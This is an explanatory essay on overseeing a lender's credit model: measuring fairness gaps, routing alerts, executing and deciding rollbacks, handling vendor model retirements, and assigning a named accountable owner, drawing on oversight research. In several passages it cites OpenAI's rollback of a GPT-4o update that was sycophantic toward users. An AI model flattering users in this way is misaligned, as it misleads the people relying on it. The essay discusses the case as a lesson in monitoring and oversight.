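Error rates and calibration can't be measured until outcomes are known. If a lending model produces a gap of 16 approvals a week, the gap will have added up to 832 people by the time the first loans are a year old.

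Refused applicants never produce an outcome, which can hide a much larger gap. Each week the lender refuses 116 applicants from the smaller group. In the example, eight of them would have repaid, so the model approves 72 of the group's 80 good borrowers, or 90%. But if 58 of the 116 would have repaid, the model would approve only 72 of 130, or 55%. The lender's records would be the same in both cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites impossibility theorems that limit how well any method can estimate a model's fairness without outcomes.

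A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, to find out whether they repay. If it approved 2% of them, each would count as 50 applicants in the calculation. The lender would have to accept the extra defaults, and lending to people who can't repay may harm them too.

The ethical problem is greater in medicine, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde point out in their review of 44 studies, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026). When a model flags a patient as high-risk, doctors may prevent the event that would have confirmed the prediction. Leaving some patients untreated to check the model is often unacceptable.

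### Complaints, staff reports and outside audits

People can notice problems that no one thought to measure. A loan officer may see that the model keeps refusing recent immigrants with good jobs, even though the lender records nothing about immigration and so computes no ratio for it. Customers can also report problems. Nirujan and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which users' reports helped developers identify failures they had not recognised.

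Complaints don't reliably show how common a problem is. A refused applicant sees only their own decision and can't compare it with others, and people who don't expect to be heard may not complain. A few similar complaints are a good reason to compute a new measure, but a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a model is fair.

Outsiders can also force an investigation. In 2020 the US consumer lender Upstart agreed to one with the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. Black, Naidu and colleagues recount the case in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). The NAACP was concerned that Upstart's model used facts about applicants' education, such as which college they had attended. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then tried different combinations of inputs,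 looking for a model that predicted about as well with a smaller gap.

They found a candidate, but it was less accurate, and it was unclear whether the law would have required Upstart to use it. The search also took so long that Upstart had updated its model before the investigation ended. An outside audit can uncover a problem that a company has missed or tolerated, but it is too slow to be the main safeguard for a model that changes every few months.

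Black, Naidu and colleagues blame the delay partly on looking only at the inputs, when the cause could lie anywhere from the choice of what to predict to how the company uses the scores. The cause is hard to find even for people with technical training. In a class exercise with 37 graduate students who had all studied machine learning, many struggled to link a harm to a plausible cause. One group attributed disparities in lending to the developers' own biases, which leaves a lender with nothing specific to fix.

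### From an alert to a person

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A November 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues suggests that research has neglected this step. They searched six databases for work on putting principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in live machine-learning systems. After removing duplicates, they had 2,131 records, of which they read 455 in full and kept 29. They added eleven studies by following references and citations, and four from conferences held in 2026. Each study had to offer something an organisation could use, such as a monitoring tool or an approval process.

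The methods in these studies often detect, document or govern one part of a model's life, but rarely connect warnings from the live system with the model's history, evidence of compliance and the people accountable for it. Accountability was among the concerns the studies addressed most often, but mainly through logs and audit records. Fewer studies offered a concrete way to assign responsibility or include human decisions in how the system runs. A company could adopt many of these tools and record an alert without anyone being responsible for responding to it.

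Nirujan and colleagues also report that badly tuned monitors produce many alerts with little guidance on which ones matter, and that some teams respond by ignoring or disabling the alerts. Responsibility for a failure may be spread over developers, data engineers, domain experts and outside suppliers, and the evidence needed to investigate it is often missing. One of the 44 studies, by Foalem and colleagues, examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for purposes such as fairness, privacy and explanation. Developers routinely logged training results and system performance, but rarely logged fairness measures or results by group.

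One exception is Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. Software extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the output of hospitals' AI tools for the same scans. When the two differ, hospital administrators can inspect the cases and feed their conclusions back into the monitoring. Using the reports also shortens the wait for outcomes, although the software can misread them.

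The review is better evidence about research than about companies, which may have arrangements they don't publish. Many of the 44 studies present designs or prototypes, and few follow a system through long use. Choosing the studies also involved a lot of judgement. The two reviewers had an agreement score of 0.28 on which full texts to include, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion.

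The lender can close this gap without new technology. When it approves a model, it can record who will receive a fairness alert, how soon that person must respond, and which data they may see.

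## How a rollback works and when to order one

If the alert about the lender's credit model reaches someone who can withdraw the model, that person can order a rollback immediately. But engineers can carry it out quickly and completely only if they prepared for it before the release.

### Restoring the old version

To roll back a model, engineers need to have kept more than its file. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a design for forecasting drug sales in which a rollback also restores the matching definitions of the model's inputs, its calibration and the data format it expects. If a lender kept only the file, and its new model took monthly income where the old one took yearly income, the restored model would treat $4,000 a month as $4,000 a year and refuse almost everyone. A cut-off score left over from the new model could have the same effect.

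*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds the versions of connected tools and the settings that route cases to one model or another. It recommends a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to go back. Rehearsing the procedure on a copy of the lender's system would expose the mistake about income before it harmed any applicant. Outside assessors can also check for this preparation. The rating scale proposed in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives the lowest score to a team that hasn't considered how to respond when its model causes harm, and only a slightly better score to a team that has a plan but hasn't considered turning the model off.

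To make the switch, engineers route new applications to the old version. They also have to rescore applications that the new model has scored but the lender hasn't yet answered. The switch can be slow for a large service. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

Engineers must also stop scheduled retraining, or that night's update could bring the same fault back. Sadeghian and colleagues include a hold on retraining in their design, with rules that depend on the reason for the rollback. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, the system can't retrain until it has received 200 clean records in a row or a long time limit has passed. If the new model simply performed worse, the hold is shorter, and retraining can resume early if the old model's accuracy collapses.

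Next, the engineers check that the old version is back. They can rerun a few hundred past applications and compare the scores with those on file, since any difference means something is still missing. The first week's approvals are a poor check on fairness, because with only 200 applicants in the smaller group, the gap in approval rates between the groups can move by about 7 percentage points either way by chance. The withdrawn model can keep scoring the same applicants in a shadow run to provide more data for the inquiry into what went wrong.

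Finally, the lender tells loan officers that the scores have changed again and tells other departments which scores to stop using. It may also need to tell refused applicants that the decision is under review.

### Choosing a fallback

Five of the 18 engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model ready. One said it was important to keep some model running, even if that meant switching to a less economical one and having to "cut the losses".

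| Fallback | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Ready quickly, with a known record | May be out of date or have the same fault |
| Simple rules, such as a limit on debt relative to income | Easy to check and explain | Less accurate, and can also disadvantage a group |
| Human decisions | Can take account of unusual circumstances | Slow, expensive and less consistent |
| Nothing | Stops further wrong decisions | Delays everyone, including good borrowers |

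Human decisions are a realistic fallback only if the lender has enough staff. At 20 minutes per application, 2,200 applications a week would occupy 18 underwriters full time. If the model continued to approve loans and people reviewed only its 1,116 weekly refusals, nine would be enough. They could correct wrongful refusals, but they wouldn't catch loans the model should have refused.

An older model may be unfair too. Suppose it approves 50% of the larger group and 46% of the smaller one. Going back to it would approve eight more people a week, half the number needed to close the gap. If it approves only 40% of the smaller group, going back would widen the gap. The lender shouldn't rely on the old model's original test results, because the applicants may have changed since then. If the gap comes from an advertising campaign that attracted people with short credit histories, an older model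 that also marks down short histories may refuse just as many of them. Running both models on last month's applicants would show whether going back would help before the lender switches.

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, since the version it restored was reportedly sycophantic too. An organisation in that position can restore an even earlier version and lose more improvements, accept a partial remedy, or use a different kind of fallback.

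An organization may also be able to limit a model without withdrawing it. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a classification of responses to real incidents, includes pausing a rollout, halting use in one country and restricting a system to low-risk sectors. Some engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues ran a separate model for each customer, so a failure for one customer didn't stop the service for the others.

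Engineers often patch a model instead of replacing it. One team's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. An engineer added a simple rule for similar spellings because retraining would have meant relabelling all the data. Such patches accumulate, and one engineer considered it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. A patch is also a poor remedy for a gap between groups if nobody knows the cause, because the rule has no particular error to correct.

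### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only future decisions. If a fault wrongly refuses 16 people a week for four weeks, 64 people have been refused loans they should have been offered, and the lender doesn't know who they are. To find them, it would have to rescore all 464 people it refused from the smaller group in that time, then invite those who should have been approved to reapply. Some will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

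The lender's records also still reflect the bad model's decisions, because they contain no repayments from people it wrongly refused. If every record shows which model version made the decision, developers can exclude the data from that period or correct for it.

Other systems may have used the scores by then. A bank might use them to set credit limits or to decide how much money to hold against losses. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design keeps forecasts that other departments have already used and issues a correction that identifies the affected versions and the follow-up required. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* mentions compensating transactions, which offset an action instead of deleting it, as a refund offsets a charge. It recommends identifying irreversible effects before release and applying stricter controls to them.

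Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is close to irreversible. A developer can take down its own copy but can't recall copies others have downloaded. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, copies spread quickly, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. The developer has to find serious problems before release because it can't roll the model back afterwards.

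### When the vendor has retired the old version

A company that downloads published weights can keep the old version for as long as it likes, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider for this. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), in a security incident the customer can disable the affected application or coordinate with the provider, while the provider can return the model to a version known to be safe.

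Vendors regularly retire old versions, and their notice periods vary:

- OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods.
- Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models, normally sets the retirement date when a model becomes generally available, 18 months ahead. It sends customers a notice at least 60 days before that date and grants no extensions.
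- Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Customers heard on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, after which requests to it would fail.

Customers can get less notice of a shutdown than they expect. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its deprecation list doesn't include a reason for the short notice, and someone complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose any variants of it they have trained.

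Some customers get a new model without choosing it. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved customers on its regional "Standard" service to GPT-5.1. They couldn't have tested GPT-5.1 on that service because it hadn't been offered there before. Microsoft does generally make a replacement available on its global service about 90 days before the old model retires. A customer can refuse automatic upgrades, but then its application stops working on the retirement date.

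Sixty days is also too short for a thorough fairness check on live decisions, since the lender needs about twelve weeks to tell whether its model breaks the four-fifths rule. Even if the lender switched to the replacement on the day the notice arrived, it would lose the old version after less than nine weeks. The lender should therefore run both versions on the same applicants while both are available, and keep a fallback that the vendor doesn't control, such as a simpler in-house model.

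A customer may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for this. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models but only hopes to make them publicly available again, so a lender can't rely on them as a fallback.

### Automatic rollback

A program can order a rollback faster than a person can. SE-ML's *Enable Automatic Roll Backs for Production Models*, a guide for engineers, recommends automatic rollback for every live machine-learning application because it shortens the time a poor model stays in use.

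The case for rolling back is strongest for technical faults. If a new version returns an error for one application in ten, or takes a minute to produce a score, the problem shows up almost at once and nobody disputes that it is a problem. The old version was working an hour ago, so going back to it is unlikely to do harm.

Signals about the quality of decisions are less reliable. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a check on incoming data that needs no information about outcomes. It caught 99.9% of the corrupted records when the corruption was blatant, with no false alarms on clean ones, but only 0.5% when the corruption was subtle. Their system also tried out each retrained model on live cases and rolled it back if it did worse than the old one. After the subtle corruption began, the system ordered a rollback in 22 of 30 runs, but in every run it did worse overall than a simple policy of retraining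 whenever a drift alarm went off.

Automatic rollback can also reject good models. In another experiment, Sadeghian and colleagues added the live trial with automatic rollback to the same simple retraining policy. When one retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction, this made results worse on 11 of 13 data streams, largely because the program rejected many models that would have been improvements. Their full system did better when retraining was given a high weight relative to errors. On four streams it beat retraining after alarms, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing, though only within a certain range of weights.

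A robot experiment in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) illustrates how much automatic rollback depends on its threshold. The researchers planted three faults in each of four runs, and a program restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. The program caught nine of the twelve faults and never rolled back a sound version. It missed all three faults in one run, where the drops stayed within 15%.

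Fairness signals are slow and noisy, and people disagree about what they mean. The lender's weekly disparity ratio falls below 0.8 by chance in about three weeks out of ten, so a program that rolled the model back whenever it did would have about a three-in-four chance of doing so within four weeks. If the old model had the same ratio, it would soon fall below 0.8 too. A longer average or a sequential test would reduce the false alarms, but neither would show whether a drop was caused by a faulty input or an advertising campaign.

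Even when a program doesn't make the decision, it can help people make it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that detection and alerts were mostly automatic, but people were still largely needed to find the cause of a problem and judge its severity. The main automatic responses were blocking bad outputs and retraining. The evidence that such tools work is thin, since 45 of the sources claimed success in live use without reporting an evaluation.

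In some systems, an operator decides whether to roll back. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes one that gradually changes a live model's inputs while monitoring prediction quality and business results. Operators can order a rollback when they see something abnormal.

The lender could also set a deadline, so that its system alerts a person and restores the old model if nobody decides within, say, two days. Sadeghian and colleagues use a similar default for new models on trial. If the outcomes needed to judge a model don't arrive in time, the system rolls the model back and raises an alert. A deadline protects applicants when an alert goes unread, but every ignored false alarm then ends in a rollback.

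### When reverting is worth the cost

The person deciding has to act before the inquiry is finished. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, H the harm that reverting would prevent during the inquiry, and C the cost of reverting. Reverting is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H.

In the lender's case, suppose a real problem would mean that a faulty input caused the whole gap and the model was wrongly refusing 16 people a week. The inquiry will take two weeks, and each wrongful refusal does $5,000 of harm, for example because the applicant has to borrow at a higher rate. Then H = 16 × 2 × $5,000 = $160,000. Reverting costs $30,000 in engineers' time and extra defaults under the less accurate old model. The lender should revert if the probability of a real problem is above $30,000 ÷ $160,000, or about 19%.

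If the decision-maker thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is faulty, the expected harm of waiting is $48,000, and they should roll the model back even though it is probably sound. Someone who put the chance at 60% would make the same decision, as would anyone who put it at 30% and valued a wrongful refusal at more than $3,125.

The threshold rises to 37.5% if the old model has a gap half as large, because reverting then prevents only $80,000 of harm. The threshold also depends on how long the inquiry takes. If the switch itself costs $10,000 and running the old model costs another $10,000 a week, the threshold is 25% for a one-week inquiry, 19% for two weeks and 16% for four.

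The rule compares reverting now with leaving the model live throughout the inquiry, but doing a quick check first may be better than either. Suppose an engineer could find out for certain in one day whether an input is faulty. If it is, waiting that day costs about $11,400, and the lender then pays $30,000 to revert. If the probability of a fault is 30%, the expected cost of checking first is 0.3 × $41,400, or about $12,400, well below the $30,000 cost of reverting immediately. If no quick check is available, the lender should revert first and investigate afterwards.

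The statistical tests don't give the probability that people were wrongly refused, because a gap can be real even if no one was. Someone has to estimate that probability from other evidence, such as whether a data supplier recently changed its format.

Harm from the rollback itself is also easy to leave out. If the new model approves five good borrowers a week whom the old one would refuse, reverting for two weeks turns away ten good borrowers. At $5,000 each, these refusals raise the cost of reverting to $80,000 and the threshold to 50%.

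Some considerations don't fit the calculation. The law may forbid the lender to keep using the model, whatever the expected cost. The rule also treats a 1% chance of 100 deaths the same as one certain death, and a hospital might reasonably be more cautious about the possible disaster.

The result also depends on how much the decision-maker cares about the applicants. They bear most of the harm, while the lender pays for the rollback. If the decision-maker counts only a tenth of the harm, the expected harm used in the decision, at a 30% chance of a fault, drops from $48,000 to $4,800 and the model stays live. It would stay live even if the fault were certain, because a tenth of $160,000 is still less than the $30,000 it costs to revert.

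## Why the last word should belong to a named person

The lender has to decide how heavily to count an applicant's loss against its own costs, because test results can't determine this. If it doesn't assign the decision to anyone, someone will still make it, perhaps an engineer who picked an alert threshold two years ago and has since left.

### What a named person adds

Even good measurements can't settle some choices about a model, such as which measure of fairness the lender should apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging a decision to be biased requires knowing the unbiased outcome. The lender doesn't know that outcome for anyone it refused. In the paper's example of hiring, a person who protects candidates' rights under EU law can't simply adopt the developer's statistical measure of fairness, because that law has relied more on context and judges' intuition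 than on statistics.

This is a reason to put people in charge, but a group could make value choices too. The first reason to choose a single person is the duty to explain decisions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who feel obliged to explain their conduct may try harder to understand the situation. An accountable owner who accepts a disparity ratio of 0.84 has to write down why. A regulator, a refused applicant's lawyer or the owner's successor can then check whether the reason was good.

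The duty can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. If the lender demands an explanation only for rollbacks, leaving a doubtful model live is easier than rolling it back. The lender should therefore also ask for written reasons when the owner does nothing after a fairness alert.

A named owner also helps with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Suppose a data supplier changed a field, a developer trained the lender's model on it, a validator checked only overall accuracy, and a manager chose the cut-off score. Each did roughly what the job required, and each can blame someone else. Nobody had the job of asking whether the model as a whole should be running.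 Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight doesn't arise incidentally, so organisations have to assign it explicitly. If the lender appoints an owner before release, one person has a duty to consider all these contributions together while there is still time to act.

Naming one person to make the final decision doesn't relieve everyone else of responsibility. According to Sterz and colleagues, several people can be responsible for the same risk if each could have affected it and knew enough about it. A developer who hides a bad test result is still responsible for hiding it.

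A person can also act faster than a group. If a committee meets every four weeks, an average of two weeks will pass before it can discuss a fault found between meetings. At 16 wrongful refusals a week, 32 people will be denied a loan in that time. An owner who acts within a day limits the number to two or three. The committee can meet sooner by holding an emergency call, but then someone needs the right to act when too few members answer.

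### What committees and automatic rules do better

Committee members can pool their knowledge and correct each other's mistakes. If five people each have a 70% chance of judging a model correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 84% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. The advantage disappears if all five rely on the same misleading report. More voters would not have helped with the GPT-4o update if they had all trusted the A/B test.

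Committees can also have trouble giving coherent reasons. Suppose three members will each approve a model only if the gap between groups has an acceptable cause and the fallback works. The first believes both, the second doubts only the fallback, and the third doubts only the cause. A majority accepts each condition, yet two of the three vote against release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The developers would learn that the committee had rejected their model for no reason that most members shared.

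An automatic rule works at any hour, applies the same criteria to every version and gives the same result however close the launch date is. It is also faster than any person, so speed is a reason to prefer a named owner to a committee, but not to an automatic rule.

But someone still has to choose the rule's limit. If the lender doesn't know who chose it and why, it keeps enforcing a judgement that nobody is responsible for defending or revising. So even a fully automatic system needs an owner for its rules.

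| | Committee | Automatic rule | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Days or weeks | Seconds | Minutes or hours, if someone is on call |
| Knowledge | Several fields | Only what its author chose to measure | One person's, plus advice |
| Consistency | Varies with who attends | The same every time | Varies with fatigue and pressure |
| Reasons | Members' reasons may conflict | Whatever its author wrote down | One account that others can challenge |
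| Main weakness | Nobody feels responsible | Can't recognise an unforeseen problem | One person's bias or absence |

The three can share the work. A release can usually wait while a committee examines the candidate, and the lender could let the committee block it. A rollback is often urgent, so the owner should be able to order one alone, with a deputy covering nights and holidays. The committee can review the decision while the fallback runs. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiology committee limits the AI tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

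### Four conditions for effective oversight

Naming someone achieves little if that person can't do the job. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Their account covers intervening while a system runs, adjusting it, and reversing faulty decisions, so it also fits a person who approves and withdraws whole models.

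**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. At release, the owner has it if the live system cannot load any version without their approval. At rollback, they need permission to order the switch, engineers who will carry it out, and a fallback that works. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is broken or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. An order to restore a model that the vendor has already shut down is also a pseudo-option. A rollback that costs the lender $30,000 is unattractive but still a real option.

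**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. The lender's owner needs to know the results for each group, the likely causes of any gap, and how the fallback has performed on recent applicants. They may also need social knowledge, such as why one group has shorter credit histories. They don't need perfect knowledge, since ordering a rollback can be sensible at a 30% chance of a fault. Sterz and colleagues think competence matters because it makes the other conditions easier to meet, so they don't make it a separate one. How much of that competence must be technical is a question to settle when choosing the owner.

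**Self-control** is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A model owner who has to sign off a new version every night, or answer alerts that are nearly all false, is in much the same position. The lender can help by sending the owner fewer decisions and allowing more time for each.

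**Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates, two duties that conflict when fairness seems to require inviting others. The head of lending has a similar conflict if a rollback would cut their bonus. Good private values may not be enough to resolve it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews and workshops with 13 hiring and banking professionals, who put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two clashed. The lender therefore has to make fairness part of the owner's job and avoid punishing them for a rollback that later proves unnecessary.

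All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. The owner of a shopping site's recommendation model can manage with less than the owner of a model that reads head scans.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in 2019 that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure and protects the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. A named model owner could easily end up in this position. For example, the lender could appoint a junior manager, give them a form to sign and a launch date they can't move, and dismiss them when the press asks about a failure.

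A case from Detroit shows how blame can fall on the wrong people. Police arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system misidentified him. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and that the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they had decided that the police would use it.

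Part of the reply comes from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The junior manager who could neither stop the launch nor see the test results doesn't meet these conditions, so the blame belongs with whoever designed the role. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

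But an owner can still get blame they don't deserve. The practical protection is to test the owner's control before anything goes wrong. The lender could have the owner order a rollback as a drill on an ordinary day and see whether it happens. Someone offered the job could ask when a predecessor last stopped a release, and turn the job down if no predecessor had the power to stop one.

The Detroit case also supports naming an owner for the decision to approve a system. The officers were easy to blame because they handled the individual match. If the city had recorded who approved the system and on what evidence of its accuracy, the chief would have found it harder to blame the arrest on poor detective work alone.

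### Green's critique of human oversight

Green argues more broadly against the belief that a human check makes a doubtful algorithm safe to use. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world on governments' use of algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input, though none of the seven defines this precisely.

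Green finds little evidence that people can do what these policies ask. A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve the output without reviewing it. Where people do have discretion, they often defer to the machine or overrule it at the wrong times. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Green mentions a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, but treats it as an exception.

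He then argues that such policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and by moving accountability from the leaders who adopt a system to the front-line staff who use it. Green thinks officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

That remedy is a decision about a whole model, so Green's objection to human oversight mostly doesn't apply to it. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, and excludes institutional control. He proposes something close to a release gate instead. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and provide experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve it before use. He would have cities follow the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments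 need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Green's proposal, however, gives approval to a public body instead of an individual. Governments have a good argument for this, because the people an algorithm affects can vote the council out. A lender's applicants can't vote out its managers or committees. A council also can't watch a system every day after approving it, so even a city needs an official who can suspend the system between meetings.

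Green's worry about false security also applies to model owners, because a signature may reassure the lender's board about a model that the owner barely examined. To get the kind of evidence Green demands, the lender could occasionally submit a candidate model with a known fault for approval, with safeguards to keep it from going live, and see whether the owner stops it. These tests may also improve the owner's judgement, since Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people recognise them later.

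### Do overseers correct discriminatory recommendations?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well people resist biased advice about job applicants. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so anyone who picked three of them had to favour one group by two to one.

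Participants first chose without AI. In three further rounds, they saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated these recommendations, basing the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
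| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who chose evenly on their own reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly when given biased recommendations, and reduced a severe bias by only about ten percentage points. The recommendations sometimes swayed even participants who rated them as poor. A loan officer reviewing one score at a time is therefore a weak defence against a biased model.

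The result applies only partly to someone who decides on whole models. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw one set of candidates at a time and never the totals. Anyone who collected the choices would have noticed the severe bias quickly, because if people chose evenly, nine or more out of ten decisions would favour the same group only about 2% of the time. A model owner sees such totals, has days instead of minutes, and can ask a validator to investigate. The participants were also members of the public with no job at stake, and none could withdraw the AI.

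An owner often receives a report that ends with the developers' recommendation to approve. The owner may still defer to it as readily as the participants deferred to the recommendations they were given, though the experiment didn't test this. For single decisions, Sterz and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's output only after they have formed their own view. The lender's owner could likewise write down which results would justify rejection before reading the developers' recommendation.

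Gaudeul and colleagues come closer to the question of whole models because they compared two. They asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on their model might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed it as often as the second group followed the fair model.

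Adherence was low in both cases, unlike in Wilson and colleagues' study, but the model still affected who was chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory one it turned into a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, so a careful release decision can't guarantee fair outcomes either. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that organisations should move from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. Someone must still decide which model staff will use in such a system.

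There is also evidence that experienced staff can partly correct a model's bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where an AI system suggests candidates and recruiters decide whom to contact. For the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the system's top choices included available women 71% as often as available men. Among the suggested candidates whom recruiters contacted, the ratio was 79%, and it rose to 85% once recruiters added people from their own searches. When recruiters skipped the suggestions, the ratio was 81%. Recruiters chose when to skip, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of that last comparison.

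The recruiters' corrections improved individual lists of candidates but did not change the model. Jobindex did not retrain it during the 27 months of the study, so recruiters had to correct for the same bias with each new vacancy. Only someone with authority over the model could have spared them that work.

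## Machine-learning expertise or business authority

The lender has to decide who should have authority over its credit model. A developer, a manager, an underwriter and a risk officer could each make a good case for having it, but each lacks something the role needs.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | Knows best | Can normally order | Stake in a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning expert | Whether to trust the tests, and what may have caused a gap | Repairs, retraining and the switch to another version | Credit for a launch, embarrassment if their own model fails |
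| Business manager | What the model earns and what a stoppage would cost | A halt to lending, extra staff, a new cut-off | Targets and a bonus that usually rise with lending |
| Domain expert | Whether a score makes sense for a particular borrower | Single decisions | May lose influence or work to the model |
| Independent risk officer | How similar models have failed | Whatever the firm lets them block | Blame for a bad release, little credit for a good one |

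The main argument for choosing a machine-learning expert as owner is that an owner who can't judge the evidence has to trust whoever summarises it. With the GPT-4o update, people needed some knowledge of the training to see that the A/B test shared the training's bias towards pleasing users. An expert can also find causes quickly, which may spare the lender a needless rollback. But knowing the cause of a gap doesn't settle whether the gap is fair. An expert who built the model would also be judging their own work, though the lender could choose one from another team.

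The head of consumer lending can halt online applications, pay for extra underwriters, or accept higher defaults for a few weeks. If nobody with those powers is involved, a recommended rollback may not happen. A needless rollback would also hurt her own results, so she is unlikely to order one lightly. But her targets depend on lending, while applicants bear most of the harm from a faulty model.

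An experienced underwriter may know that recent immigrants have short credit histories because they are new to the country, and that many of them repay reliably. In medicine, the domain expert often runs the service too, like the clinical lead who can suspend a tool for reading head scans. An underwriter seldom has that much authority. Underwriters also see one file at a time, and those who think the model threatens their jobs have a reason to find fault with it.

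A risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on launches can refuse one without losing income. Banking supervisors want reviewers with enough expertise and standing for "effective challenge", meaning criticism that can change a model. But if the lender blames the officer for every bad release and gives no credit for good ones, refusing is safer for the officer. If the officer refuses a better model, the lender keeps rejecting applicants whom that model would have approved.

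### Who chooses the fairness measure

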